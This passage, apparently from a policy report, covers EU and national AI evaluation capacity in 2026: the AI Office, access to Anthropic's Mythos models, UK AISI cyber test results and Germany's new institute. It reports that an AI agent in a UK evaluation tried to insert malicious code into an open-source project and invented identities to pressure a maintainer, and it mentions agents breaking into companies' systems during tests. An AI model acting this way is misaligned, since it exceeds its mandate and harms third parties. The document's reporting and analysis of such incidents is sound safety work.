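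The Office's testers probably lack some classified knowledge, but nobody has published what secret material they can see. The panel's experts have signed declarations of confidentiality, which aren't security clearances, and a European government is unlikely to share its secrets with an American-led consortium. A national institute could work around this by turning secret knowledge into a test and giving the Office only the score. The Office would then have to act on a result it couldn't check, and a provider ordered to withdraw its model would object.

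Language work is easier to share. If the Office asked one model the 699 prompts of the February 2025 exercise in all 24 official languages, it would get 16,776 answers. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks, to grade them. If national bodies provided a native speaker for each language, each speaker would need about three days. The Office requires its recruits to know two EU languages, but that doesn't guarantee that it has a Maltese or Estonian speaker who can also recognise a dangerous answer.

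A human uplift study on biological weapons would need a laboratory, harmless substitute organisms and volunteers, because testers have to see whether novices can get an experiment to work. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has nuclear laboratories, but the Office's tender and job descriptions do not mention a laboratory for biological trials. National defence or health institutes therefore seem better placed to run these studies, though this is mostly an inference. They could do so without the developer's model weights.

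### What only Brussels has

The Office does, however, have legal power over providers, which no national institute can replace. A French tester who finds something alarming can publish the result or contact the company, while the Commission can go as far as a recall. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned that possibility on 11 September, when a journalist asked him about OpenAI's agents. He said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

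The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

The Office also lets developers deal with one body instead of 27 states, which is convenient for them and makes testing safer. If every member state obtained the weights of a new model, there would be 27 more copies that could be stolen. National testers would add the least risk by working on a model the Office had already obtained, in the Commission's secure environment once it exists. The Office can arrange this by appointing them as experts for the evaluation. Institutes that want to keep their tests secret from both the Commission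 and the developer may find this arrangement unattractive.

### Is the Office big enough?

The Commission presents its resources as adequate for enforcing the Act. When the Parliament asked about technical capacity, Virkkunen pointed to the size and skills of the safety unit, and Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced". The Commission also expects developers to do most of the testing. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen said companies weren't putting enough time and resources into testing, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. If developers and their outside evaluators tested properly, the Office could check their work and rerun only the tests with the most doubtful results, and 40 people might be able to do much of that.

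The think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. An earlier opinion piece in the European Business Review complained that Britain's institute had over 150 staff, five times the EU's capacity, though it had no law to enforce. On 2026 staff figures, the ratio would be closer to four. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the British institute does a lot of research that a regulator can read for free, and it has to negotiate for information that the AI Office can demand.

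On staff numbers, though, the critics have the stronger case. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, its two enforcement units will have about 111 people, including the lawyers and paralegals. That would be well over halfway to Pour Demain's figure with three years to go, but many of the recruits wouldn't be testers, and the posts still depend on the budget. The Commission's plan to expand the two units by more than half also suggests that it considers them too small now.

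## April to autumn 2026, restricted access to Claude Mythos and Germany's new institute

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that European governments most wanted to examine that year. Anthropic described it as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and withheld it from general release. Britain's AI Security Institute published test results the same month, but as far as is publicly known, no EU body tested any version before September. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers four months after the announcement. Between April and September, Germany decided that it needed its own institute.

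### A restricted model and a British test

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find weaknesses in their own software. heise's *Anthropic*, which relays reporting by Politico, put twelve technology companies in the core group, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Another 40 organisations reportedly had access, but Anthropic didn't name them. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in making its model sound formidable, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics accused it of exaggerating.

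The British test was therefore useful well beyond Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

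Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 11%. Even at that rate, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. The model was still making progress near that limit, so a larger allowance would probably have raised its score. The score might well have been lower on a real network, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control technology, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result is little evidence of its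 skill with industrial equipment.

In May UK AISI tested a newer version of the preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally capable versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The first successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Anthropic had changed the model without changing its name, so a government that tested Mythos only in April could have had outdated information about its capabilities a month later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the April version of Mythos.

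### Who in Europe had access, and when

Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said in April that her agency had not been able to test Claude Mythos but had gained some insight into it from conversations with the developers, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Politico asked eight European cybersecurity authorities, and only BSI had been in contact with Anthropic.

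Banks were also worried about Mythos. The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports that the central bank and the financial supervisor BaFin joined the banks' talks about its risks, and that BaFin warned firms to be ready to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities quickly. A few days later, the central bank's president, Joachim Nagel, said that all relevant institutions should have access to such technology. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that he was concerned about both distorted competition and misuse.

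OpenAI was more forthcoming. In May George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with Europe, offered the Commission access to a new model and said OpenAI had begun contacting member states. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* adds that Anthropic had declined the previous week to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* also mentions White House concerns about sharing Mythos more widely.

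Commission officials had planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, at the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA official confirmed that the agency still had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes continuing talks about how to make access secure.

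In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the full version without Fable's blocks on cybersecurity and biotechnology, for authorities and selected partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all non-Americans, including its own employees. The apparent cause was a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that users could get around Fable's safeguards, according to taz's *Anthropic und die US-Regierung*. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide, as stol.it's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* explains. The company objected that the flaw was narrow and that models such as GPT-5.5 had the same ability. News.at's *Anthropic sperrt Top-KI-Modell nach Regierungsanordnung* quotes the Austrian Green politician Süleyman Zorba, who complained that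 no European authority could do anything about such an order.

dpa-AFX's *Dobrindt warnt* reported that Germany still had no access on 16 June, although the government said it had been in talks with Anthropic. The Commission also kept talking to the company. On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). It lifted the ban four days later, as ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026) reported on 1 July. This did little for European testers at first. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that Fable 5 returned to general use but Mythos 5 remained reserved for approved American organisations.

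ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September.

| Date in 2026 | Germany | France | ENISA | AI Office |
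|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | BSI in talks with Anthropic, no test | Unclear | No access | No access reported |
| May | No Mythos access; OpenAI contacting member states | Unclear; OpenAI contacting member states | No Mythos access | No Mythos access; OpenAI's offer made to the Commission |
| Early June | No access, still in talks | Unclear | Offer from Anthropic, terms unsettled | No access reported |
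| 12 to 30 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 switched off | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 switched off | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 switched off, talks continuing | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 switched off |
| July, after the ban | Fable 5 only | Fable 5 only | Fable 5 only, talks continuing | Fable 5 only |
| 10 September | No Mythos access reported | No Mythos access reported | Testing Mythos 5, not 5.1 | No separate access reported |

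France's position is the hardest to establish. If ANSSI was among Politico's eight authorities, it had no contact with Anthropic in April. France could not have had access to Mythos 5 from mid-June until at least early July, because of the shutdown and the later restriction to American organisations. But ANSSI could have seen another version confidentially.

The AI Office's absence is odder, because the Commission was negotiating on behalf of an agency that doesn't supervise AI models. A model that only American organisations can use is arguably not on the EU market, so the AI Office might have had no authority over Mythos 5 even after its powers took effect. But Fable 5 was on the market, and Techzine describes it as the same model with more restrictions. From 2 August the Office could in principle have demanded Fable's weights and tested the abilities its safeguards block, but there is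 no public sign that it tried.

### Germany's decision of 8 June and the start in Berlin

The idea of a German institute predated Mythos. Kira, a nonprofit centre on AI risks, sent its proposal to the chancellery and several ministries in March 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *AI Security Institute* (2025). Researchers published a broader concept that October. Mythos gave the government a reason to hurry, particularly once people in Germany began to discuss an attack on the financial system.

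The National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June to set up the institute. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, it was to begin as a "virtual" institution using the staff and skills of BSI and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The interior and digital ministries lead the project. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted world-class experts who could quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government, and he cited the British institute as an example to follow.

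By early August a ministry spokesperson said that this core was operational and already in contact with the French and British institutes and the AI Office, according to Pralle and colleagues. AISI Germany officially opened in Berlin on 31 August, without a ceremony. BSI is responsible for "security", meaning the protection of AI systems and their data from attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency is responsible for "safety", meaning unintended errors. dpa-AFX gave the examples of a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical program that misses a tumour on an X-ray.

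These examples come from product safety and do not make clear who would test whether a general-purpose model can escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Neither authority is an obvious choice for that work. dpa-AFX also pointed out that the boundary can blur. The agents that broke into real companies' systems during tests are an example. This was a safety failure because nobody had asked them to do it, and it was also a security problem for the companies.

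The institute is to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced models, advise the federal government, and work with European and transatlantic partners on common standards. It will also share security-relevant findings with businesses and civil society. It has no regulatory powers. Neither dpa-AFX nor Pralle and colleagues give an official budget or staff number, so the number of models it could test in a year is unclear.

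The government plans to give the institute more subjects and more capacity in a second phase. It hasn't announced a date, and in July it told parliament that it couldn't yet give details of the permanent legal form. The location is also undecided. The Saarland has offered to pay the institute's rent for a time, and Bavaria has campaigned for Munich. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will mostly advise ministries there, sometimes with classified material, and because specialists may be easier to recruit there.

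### Did Britain get access because it had an institute?

The case for a German institute rests partly on Britain's success with Mythos. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, says that developers voluntarily share unreleased models with the British institute because of its research reputation and practical skill, and because they benefit from its expertise. If that is right, Germany can gain access by building an equally good institute.

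Some evidence supports this. The British institute had tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and had a demanding test, The Last Ones, ready when Mythos appeared, so it could offer the test to Anthropic almost immediately. BSI understood cyberattacks and had Anthropic's attention, but Anthropic only held conversations with it.

Other countries' experience, however, suggests that having an institute was not enough to gain access. Bitkom lists nine countries that already had one, including France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Yet CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* says that Britain's was the only government body outside the United States involved in the Mythos release. Close ties with Washington can't have been enough either, since Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance as Britain and the United States. Britain had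 both those ties and an unusually capable institute, and it is unclear from the April release alone which mattered more.

The September case is a better test of whether competence guarantees access, because Britain still had its institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations got it. The FT called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute until after its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also covered the report. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. The institute presumably hadn't become less competent over the summer, so if the report is accurate, competence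 didn't guarantee access.

By then the US government had set out a policy that could produce such a result. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order from early June under which developers can choose to give the American government an exclusive preview of certain models before any other "trusted partner". The threshold for inclusion is classified. A British or German institute could therefore have to wait for access, however capable it is.

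But Anthropic hasn't explained its decision, and one withheld model may be an exception. Only a week or so earlier, OpenAI had let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more exclusions and thinks an AI strategy relying on the institute for more than two years "is unserious". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

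ENISA, a cybersecurity agency without an AI safety institute's mandate, got access to Mythos 5 through months of political pressure. Its access was more limited than Britain's and came later. Access for defensive use lets an agency look for weaknesses in software it wants to protect, but may not let it measure how dangerous the model is and publish the result.

The most plausible explanation is that the British institute made it worthwhile for Anthropic to agree, while relations with Washington affected whether Anthropic felt free to. Germany can build the institute but has much less influence over Washington, so an institute alone would probably not have got it access to Mythos in April. A German institute could have tested GPT-5.5, which was on the market by the time of the June order and did as well on The Last Ones as the April version of Mythos. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head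 of information security, expected freely available models to reach similar abilities within seven to ten months, according to taz. A team with its own test networks could examine those models without permission, though it would see the dangers some months after the Americans had.

### The dispute over the institute's design

#### How much it should cover

Bitkom wants the institute to study only how the most advanced models affect Germany's national security and sovereignty. Its list covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and explicitly excludes employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want those subjects included. Their proposal also covers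 AI in healthcare, public services and law enforcement. Kevin Baum, who co-wrote the proposal, warned against simply building another centre and adding to fragmentation.

Pralle and colleagues' position is closer to Bitkom's. They argue for extending the institute's work beyond cybersecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to loss of control. They would also include specialised models that the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk might miss, such as a model trained on genomes that could help design a dangerous pathogen. But they concede that too wide a definition would overstretch the institute.

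A team of ten or twenty people can't both test models for bioweapons risks and audit recruitment software well. The narrow view is therefore more convincing for the first few years, especially as other German authorities already deal with employment and data protection. Developers may also prefer it because, as Pralle and colleagues point out, they want to know whether their scientific partner could later be given regulatory tasks. But AISI Germany's initial arrangement doesn't fit the narrow view very well. dpa-AFX describes the Federal Network Agency's safety role as including cars and medical devices, while no one is clearly responsible for biological weapons risks.

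#### Pay and legal form

A German rule forbids organisations funded mainly by the federal government from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Bitkom and Kira both want an exemption for the institute. Bitkom thinks the mission and the quality of the team will attract top specialists more than salaries will, but that the institute must still be able to pay above public scales. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023.

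Bitkom asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. Other proposals start at €60 million. These proposals come from outside the government and use the British institute's budget of £66 million a year as their benchmark. On Bitkom's figures, the British institute has about €76 million and over 250 staff, or roughly €300,000 per employee. That is about three times the cost per post assumed earlier for France, although the British figure covers more than pay. Bitkom's €75 million a year would be about 28 times what Inria would spend annually on its new €13.5 million evaluation programme if it spread the money over five years.

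Under Bitkom's proposal, the institute would receive its money in stages as it hires people with the right reputation. That protects taxpayers from paying for an expensive institute without experts, but well-known researchers may not join until they know the money is there. A guaranteed budget for the technical director and a first team would avoid this deadlock.

Bitkom, Kira, and Pralle and colleagues all favour making the institute a limited liability company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. Their example is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law allows SPRIND to decide for itself to pay more where it has compelling reasons, and to carry 30% of its annual federal allocation into later years. Under the same rule, an institute with a budget of €75 million could keep €22.5 million for a sudden series of model releases instead of having to spend it by December.

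Pralle and colleagues attribute these freedoms to SPRIND's special law. A company without such a law would gain much less, and a public authority might obtain similar exemptions. The British institute sits inside a ministry and pays better than the rest of the civil service, which suggests that a company isn't strictly necessary.

A GmbH also wouldn't give the institute the independence Kira wants. The federal government would be the only shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch worries about what a new government could do with that influence. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and gave more weight to national security and competitiveness. Wählisch wants stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The German government could choose to write these protections into the company's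 founding documents.

#### Distance from regulators

The hardest disagreement is about what happens to a secret that a developer shares. AISI Germany may have no regulatory powers of its own, but its first two members, the Federal Network Agency and BSI, are both regulators. In July 2026 the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) said that under the AI Act it coordinates enforcement in Germany and supervises AI in product sectors that previously had no regulator. BSI has enforcement powers over information security.

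Pralle and colleagues write that a developer might fear telling the institute in confidence about a weakness in its model, because the Federal Network Agency could learn of it and ask the Commission to use its powers over the company. The AI Act allows such a request if the agency needs it for its own supervision. To prevent such cases, they suggest that the institute give both authorities only general findings that don't concern a particular developer. This will be difficult in the first phase, because the institute draws on the authorities' own staff, who can't forget what developers have told them.

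Wählisch, who teaches international relations at the University of Birmingham, has the opposite worry, that an institute can discover a serious danger and have no way to make anyone act on it. He asks which authority could demand a correction, when the institute would have to tell BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office, and when the public should know. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to criticise them, and a developer can advertise a government test without saying what the testers found. He would judge the institute by whether its work leads a company to change a model or helps an authority prevent an incident.

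Developers' decisions in 2026 give limited support to the case for keeping evaluators at a distance from regulators. Anthropic made its main European offer to ENISA, which can't fine it under the AI Act. But OpenAI offered access to the Commission, which would be able to fine it three months later, and Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, which has no regulatory powers. Distance from regulators may help, but developers also weigh other things.

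The government could ease both worries by setting the rules before the institute receives its first model. The institute could keep ordinary findings confidential but be required to warn the AI Office about specified dangers, such as a model on the market that can take over a defended company network without help. Developers would then know what they were agreeing to. Some might still refuse, and a threshold that seems sensible for today's models could be too low or too high a year later.

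The institute also has to keep its own tests from causing harm. In July 2026, according to Wählisch, an AI agent in one of the British institute's evaluations tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on a maintainer. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and weren't actively watching it. They discovered and disclosed the incident themselves. If an experienced team can make this mistake, a new institute with borrowed staff should probably start with closed networks, even though these make some tests less realistic.

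### AISI Germany and INESIA compared

When the council made its decision, Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. So far the comparison with France fits best. Wildberger wanted an institute like Britain's, but the government opened something much more like INESIA, a joint effort by existing public bodies under two parts of the government.

| Point | INESIA | AISI Germany |
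|---|---|---|
| Creation | Launched 31 January 2025 | Decided 8 June 2026, opened 31 August 2026 |
| Members | ANSSI, Inria, LNE, PEReN | BSI, Federal Network Agency |
| Direction | Prime minister's security secretariat and an economy ministry directorate | Interior and digital ministries |
| Legal form | No legal personality of its own | Undecided; virtual in the first phase |
| Regulatory powers | None | None |
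| Scope | Systemic risks, support for regulation, performance and reliability | Security and safety of advanced models; broader in the second phase |
| Work programme | Eleven projects for 2026 and 2027 | None reported |
| Official budget and staff | None found | None reported |
| Planned change of structure | None announced | Second phase, without a date |

In practice, the French and German institutes differ most in who does the research. France put Inria's scientists and LNE's experienced testers inside its institute. Germany has strong AI and cybersecurity research centres, but the first phase of its institute relies on two authorities that mainly do other work. BSI is a natural counterpart to ANSSI, but the German institute has no equivalent of LNE. To find out how far an automated judge's errors distort a result, it will need help from outside or from its French partners, with whom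 Germany agreed in July to coordinate evaluations.

INESIA is close to regulation for a different reason. One of its three missions is to support regulators, and it plans to build tools for them. A developer worried about confidential information reaching an authority therefore has reason to ask questions in both France and Germany. The German arrangement looks riskier because the Federal Network Agency itself enforces the AI Act.

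Germany's plans are also less settled, which may be an advantage. INESIA's members have published a programme and worked together for more than a year and a half, but there is no sign of a single employer or a common budget. Germany could still create both in its second phase. If it chooses a GmbH, the institute could hire its own testers and sign access agreements with developers in its own name, neither of which INESIA can do.

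## July 2026 onward, the Franco-German agreement and the states without an institute

On 17 July 2026, the French and German governments agreed that AISI Germany, which opened six weeks later, would work with INESIA. Their ministers met at Augustusburg palace in Brühl, near Bonn, and set out the agreement in a short paragraph of the joint ministerial council's conclusions and in a separate declaration by the two digital ministers. Judging by press reports, the declaration is more ambitious than the paragraph in the conclusions.

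### What the two governments promised

The German Federal Government's *Conclusion of the 26. Franco-German Ministerial Council* (2026) has three sentences on cooperation between INESIA and its German counterpart. The two bodies will "share best practices and build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise", and the two countries will deepen their institutional cooperation and contribute to European efforts. The paragraph includes no budget, date or named project, and it doesn't mention the AI Office, NATO or the United Nations. It appears in the chapter on strengthening society, just before a passage on protecting minors online.

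The ministers' declaration is clearer about who will cooperate. Infobae's *Alemania y Francia acuerdan más cooperación en materia de seguridad en nuevas tecnologías* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, lists the German digital and interior ministries and the German institute. For France, it lists the security secretariat (SGDSN) and the enterprise directorate (DGE), which direct INESIA and will work through it. The report doesn't mention INESIA's four members, which employ the engineers and own the tests, so SGDSN and DGE still have to turn the agreement into work for them.

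According to EFE, the two governments said that controlling the consequences of frontier AI was fundamental to national and international security. The ministers, Karsten Wildberger and Anne Le Hénanff, also discussed Claude Mythos's hacking abilities. Neither country had reported access to Mythos at that point, so they had no test results to exchange.

The promise to help Brussels comes from press coverage of the declaration. Alliancy reported that Paris and Berlin wanted to strengthen the AI Office's expertise and build a European capacity for evaluating models, so that the work wouldn't be left to private laboratories and foreign authorities. It's unclear how they plan to strengthen the Office. They could lend it testers, give it tests or send it results. Testers would stay useful for longer than results, because they can work on new models, whereas results go out of date when the developer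 updates the model.

Alliancy reported that the two governments also want to extend their cooperation to the EU, NATO and the United Nations. NATO is an obvious place to discuss a model that can attack computer networks, and its members are used to exchanging secrets. But Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are in the EU but not in NATO, so a finding that France and Germany shared only through NATO would not reach four of the states the AI Office serves.

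Press accounts differ on whether any projects exist yet. Alliancy found no operational projects or funding in the declaration. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that, according to the same announcement, certain projects are already in the works to give the two countries a shared voice in the global AI market. Both accounts could be right if the governments mentioned projects without describing them. The word "market" suggests that some of these projects concern industry rather than testing.

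### How much the agreement adds

Germany has made a very similar agreement with Britain. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* reproduces the text, in which the two governments promise to "deepen institutional cooperation and support mutual development". EFE's Spanish version of the Franco-German aim matches this wording almost exactly. Both agreements also include a promise to build capability by exchanging knowledge and expertise, so officials in Berlin probably used one draft for both partners.

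The British version is slightly more specific. Britain and Germany will share best practice on AI evaluation (including what advanced AI means for cybersecurity), align their research priorities, and try new forms of collaboration between their teams. A new German institute could arguably learn more from the British one than from INESIA, because the British institute has tested far more frontier models. But Britain is outside the EU, and its institute has no role in the AI Act's procedures. Wildberger said the cooperation with Britain was open by design and took account of the AI Office's powers.

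In the same council conclusions, France and Germany go into more detail about building advanced AI than about testing it. They plan to set up the entities that will run a European Frontier AI initiative, with computing power, research and investment, and expect a third member state to join before the end of the summer. They also want to extend the research cooperation between Inria and the German research centre DFKI to other EU countries. The paragraph on the safety institutes has no comparable next step.

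Inria and DFKI's work may matter more for testing than that paragraph. On 18 June the two signed an agreement for a joint centre that will research secure and trustworthy AI, with offices in both countries. According to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's digital sovereignty* (2026), the centre is open to universities, companies and public administrations from other European countries, and the partners planned to start setting it up in July. The centre isn't an evaluation body, but it could give AISI Germany, which has no research organisation in its first phase, access to people who study evaluation methods.

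France and Germany held a separate defence and security council at Nörvenich on the same day. The German Federal Government's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026) covers nuclear deterrence, missiles and space but not the AI institutes. It mentions AI only in a plan to examine a sovereign European "digital backbone" for military data. The two countries may still exchange classified findings about AI models through their cyber agencies, but they didn't announce this in July.

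The clearest follow-up is the contact with INESIA that the German digital ministry reported in early August, but that could mean anything from a video call to a joint test. Stronger evidence of cooperation would be a French engineer working in Berlin, a set of exercises that both institutes use, or two evaluations of the same model with an explanation of why the scores differ.

### States that supervise AI without a safety institute

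The AI Act requires all 27 member states to designate authorities, but not all of these can test a frontier model. Most are regulators, not safety institutes. Some also test products, for example to check whether a connected device leaks data, but that is very different from evaluating what a general-purpose model can do.

Germany separates its regulators from its institute by law. According to Pralle and colleagues, the country's AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act names the authorities, while the government expects its institute to complement the AI Act's supervisors without duplicating their work. In other countries, a body's name can be misleading. Poland's draft law provided for a Commission on the Development and Security of AI, which sounds like an institute but would be a supervisor. Ireland planned a national AI Office to coordinate its many authorities, but that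 office would have none of the powers of the EU AI Office in Brussels.

The table is most reliable on the legal mandates that governments had set by the end of 2025. Since then, any of these bodies may have hired frontier-model testers, and another government may have announced an institute. Entries marked "Not established" are unknown rather than zero.

| Body | Mandate | Kind of testing | Staff | Laboratory | Role in the international network |
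|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA, France | Evaluation and research, no regulatory powers | Advanced models in joint exercises; products | No official total | Its members' | Member |
| AISI Germany | Evaluation and advice, no regulatory powers | Advanced models, planned | No official total | Draws on two federal authorities | Germany intends it to take part |
| AESIA, Spain | Supervision of AI systems, guidance for companies | Mainly supervision | About 80 planned | Not established | Through the EU |
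| AgID, Italy | Approval and monitoring of bodies that certify AI products | Supervision only | Not established | Not established | Through the EU |
| ACN, Italy | Market surveillance of AI, national cybersecurity | Security of products | About 800 planned by 2027, for all its tasks | National centre for testing equipment in critical networks | Through the EU |
| Data protection authority, Netherlands | Data protection, coordination of algorithm oversight | Chatbots, through public interfaces | Not established | Not established | Through the EU |
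| Digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), Netherlands | Networks and connected equipment | Products | Not established | Equipment testing | Through the EU |

Spain created AESIA by royal decree in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and put it in A Coruña. The agency is a supervisor, and Spain's best-known practical exercise was a trial in which companies applied the Act's future requirements to their own high-risk systems with official guidance. Such a trial shows whether a company understands the law, but provides very little evidence of whether the underlying model could help an intruder. If Spain wanted to test frontier models, a better starting point might be the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which runs one of Europe's largest public supercomputers and has trained language models for the Spanish government. AESIA could then use the center's results without building its own laboratory.

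Italy split the work in its AI law of September 2025. AgID, the digital agency, approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI products. ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, inspects, imposes penalties and deals with Brussels. The financial supervisors remain responsible for their own sector. ACN comes closest to having a testing culture, since its evaluation centre examines hardware and software for the country's critical networks. ANSSI does similar work, which underlies SEPIA, the French project on the security of AI products, and the two agencies could probably use the same methods. But ACN is also the regulator, so a developer reluctant to share secrets with a German institute close to the Federal Network Agency would be even more reluctant to share them with ACN. Italy signed the Seoul statement but wasn't a founding member of the network that came out of it.

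The Dutch case shows that a supervisor can usefully test a general-purpose chatbot without a laboratory. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the data protection authority asked four well-known chatbots for voting advice and compared their answers with those of established voting guides. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in 56% of cases, regardless of the voter's views. The authority needed only the public interface and a good set of invented voters, though it couldn't have measured hacking ability this way.

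A Dutch, Spanish or Italian authority could do many more tests like this one, and for some risks such tests are enough. But if Anthropic or OpenAI offered one of these authorities a model without safeguards for a week, the authority would need secure computers, a set of secret exercises and people who had tested models this way before. The French and German institutes are still assembling these.

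### What a state without an institute can learn today

Suppose that INESIA finds a way to bypass a popular American model's safeguards in French, and that a Slovenian company sells schools an exam-marking program built on the same model. The Slovenian authority would want to know. It has several ways to find out, but it would not receive the French result automatically.

The simplest way for INESIA to share its findings with the Slovenian authority is to publish them. If it includes its method and enough examples, the authority can translate the prompts and try them on the program. With only a success rate, the authority would know there is a problem in French, but not whether it exists in Slovene or in a product with its own filters. The international network's public guide to good practice would also help the authority check the quality of a French or German report.

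The AI Board is the best official channel, because a finding presented there reaches all 27 governments, but France and Germany don't have to present anything. The Slovenian authority could also use its right to request information from the AI Office about the model that a high-risk system is built on. A program that marks exams is likely to count as high-risk, but the rules for such systems don't apply until December 2027, so this right is probably of little use before then. Even then, the Office can't share a result that INESIA never gave it.

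Slovenia would be better informed if a regulator, rather than an institute, had found the problem. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that finds an AI system breaking the rules must inform the Commission and the other member states if the breach extends beyond its own country. This duty covers Germany's Federal Network Agency but not AISI Germany or INESIA, which aren't market surveillance authorities, even though they are the most likely to discover an unusual danger.

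In cybersecurity, national computer emergency teams, including those at ANSSI and BSI, exchange warnings every day through an EU network for which ENISA provides the secretariat. If German testers used an AI model to find a security flaw in hospital software, they could warn Slovenia within hours. Hospitals could then fix the flaw, but the warning would not have to include anything about the model, such as how many other flaws it found or how much help it needed.

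A small state could also make its own agreement with France or Germany, or hire experts from the EU's scientific panel. It could offer native speakers to grade answers in its own language in exchange for French or German results.

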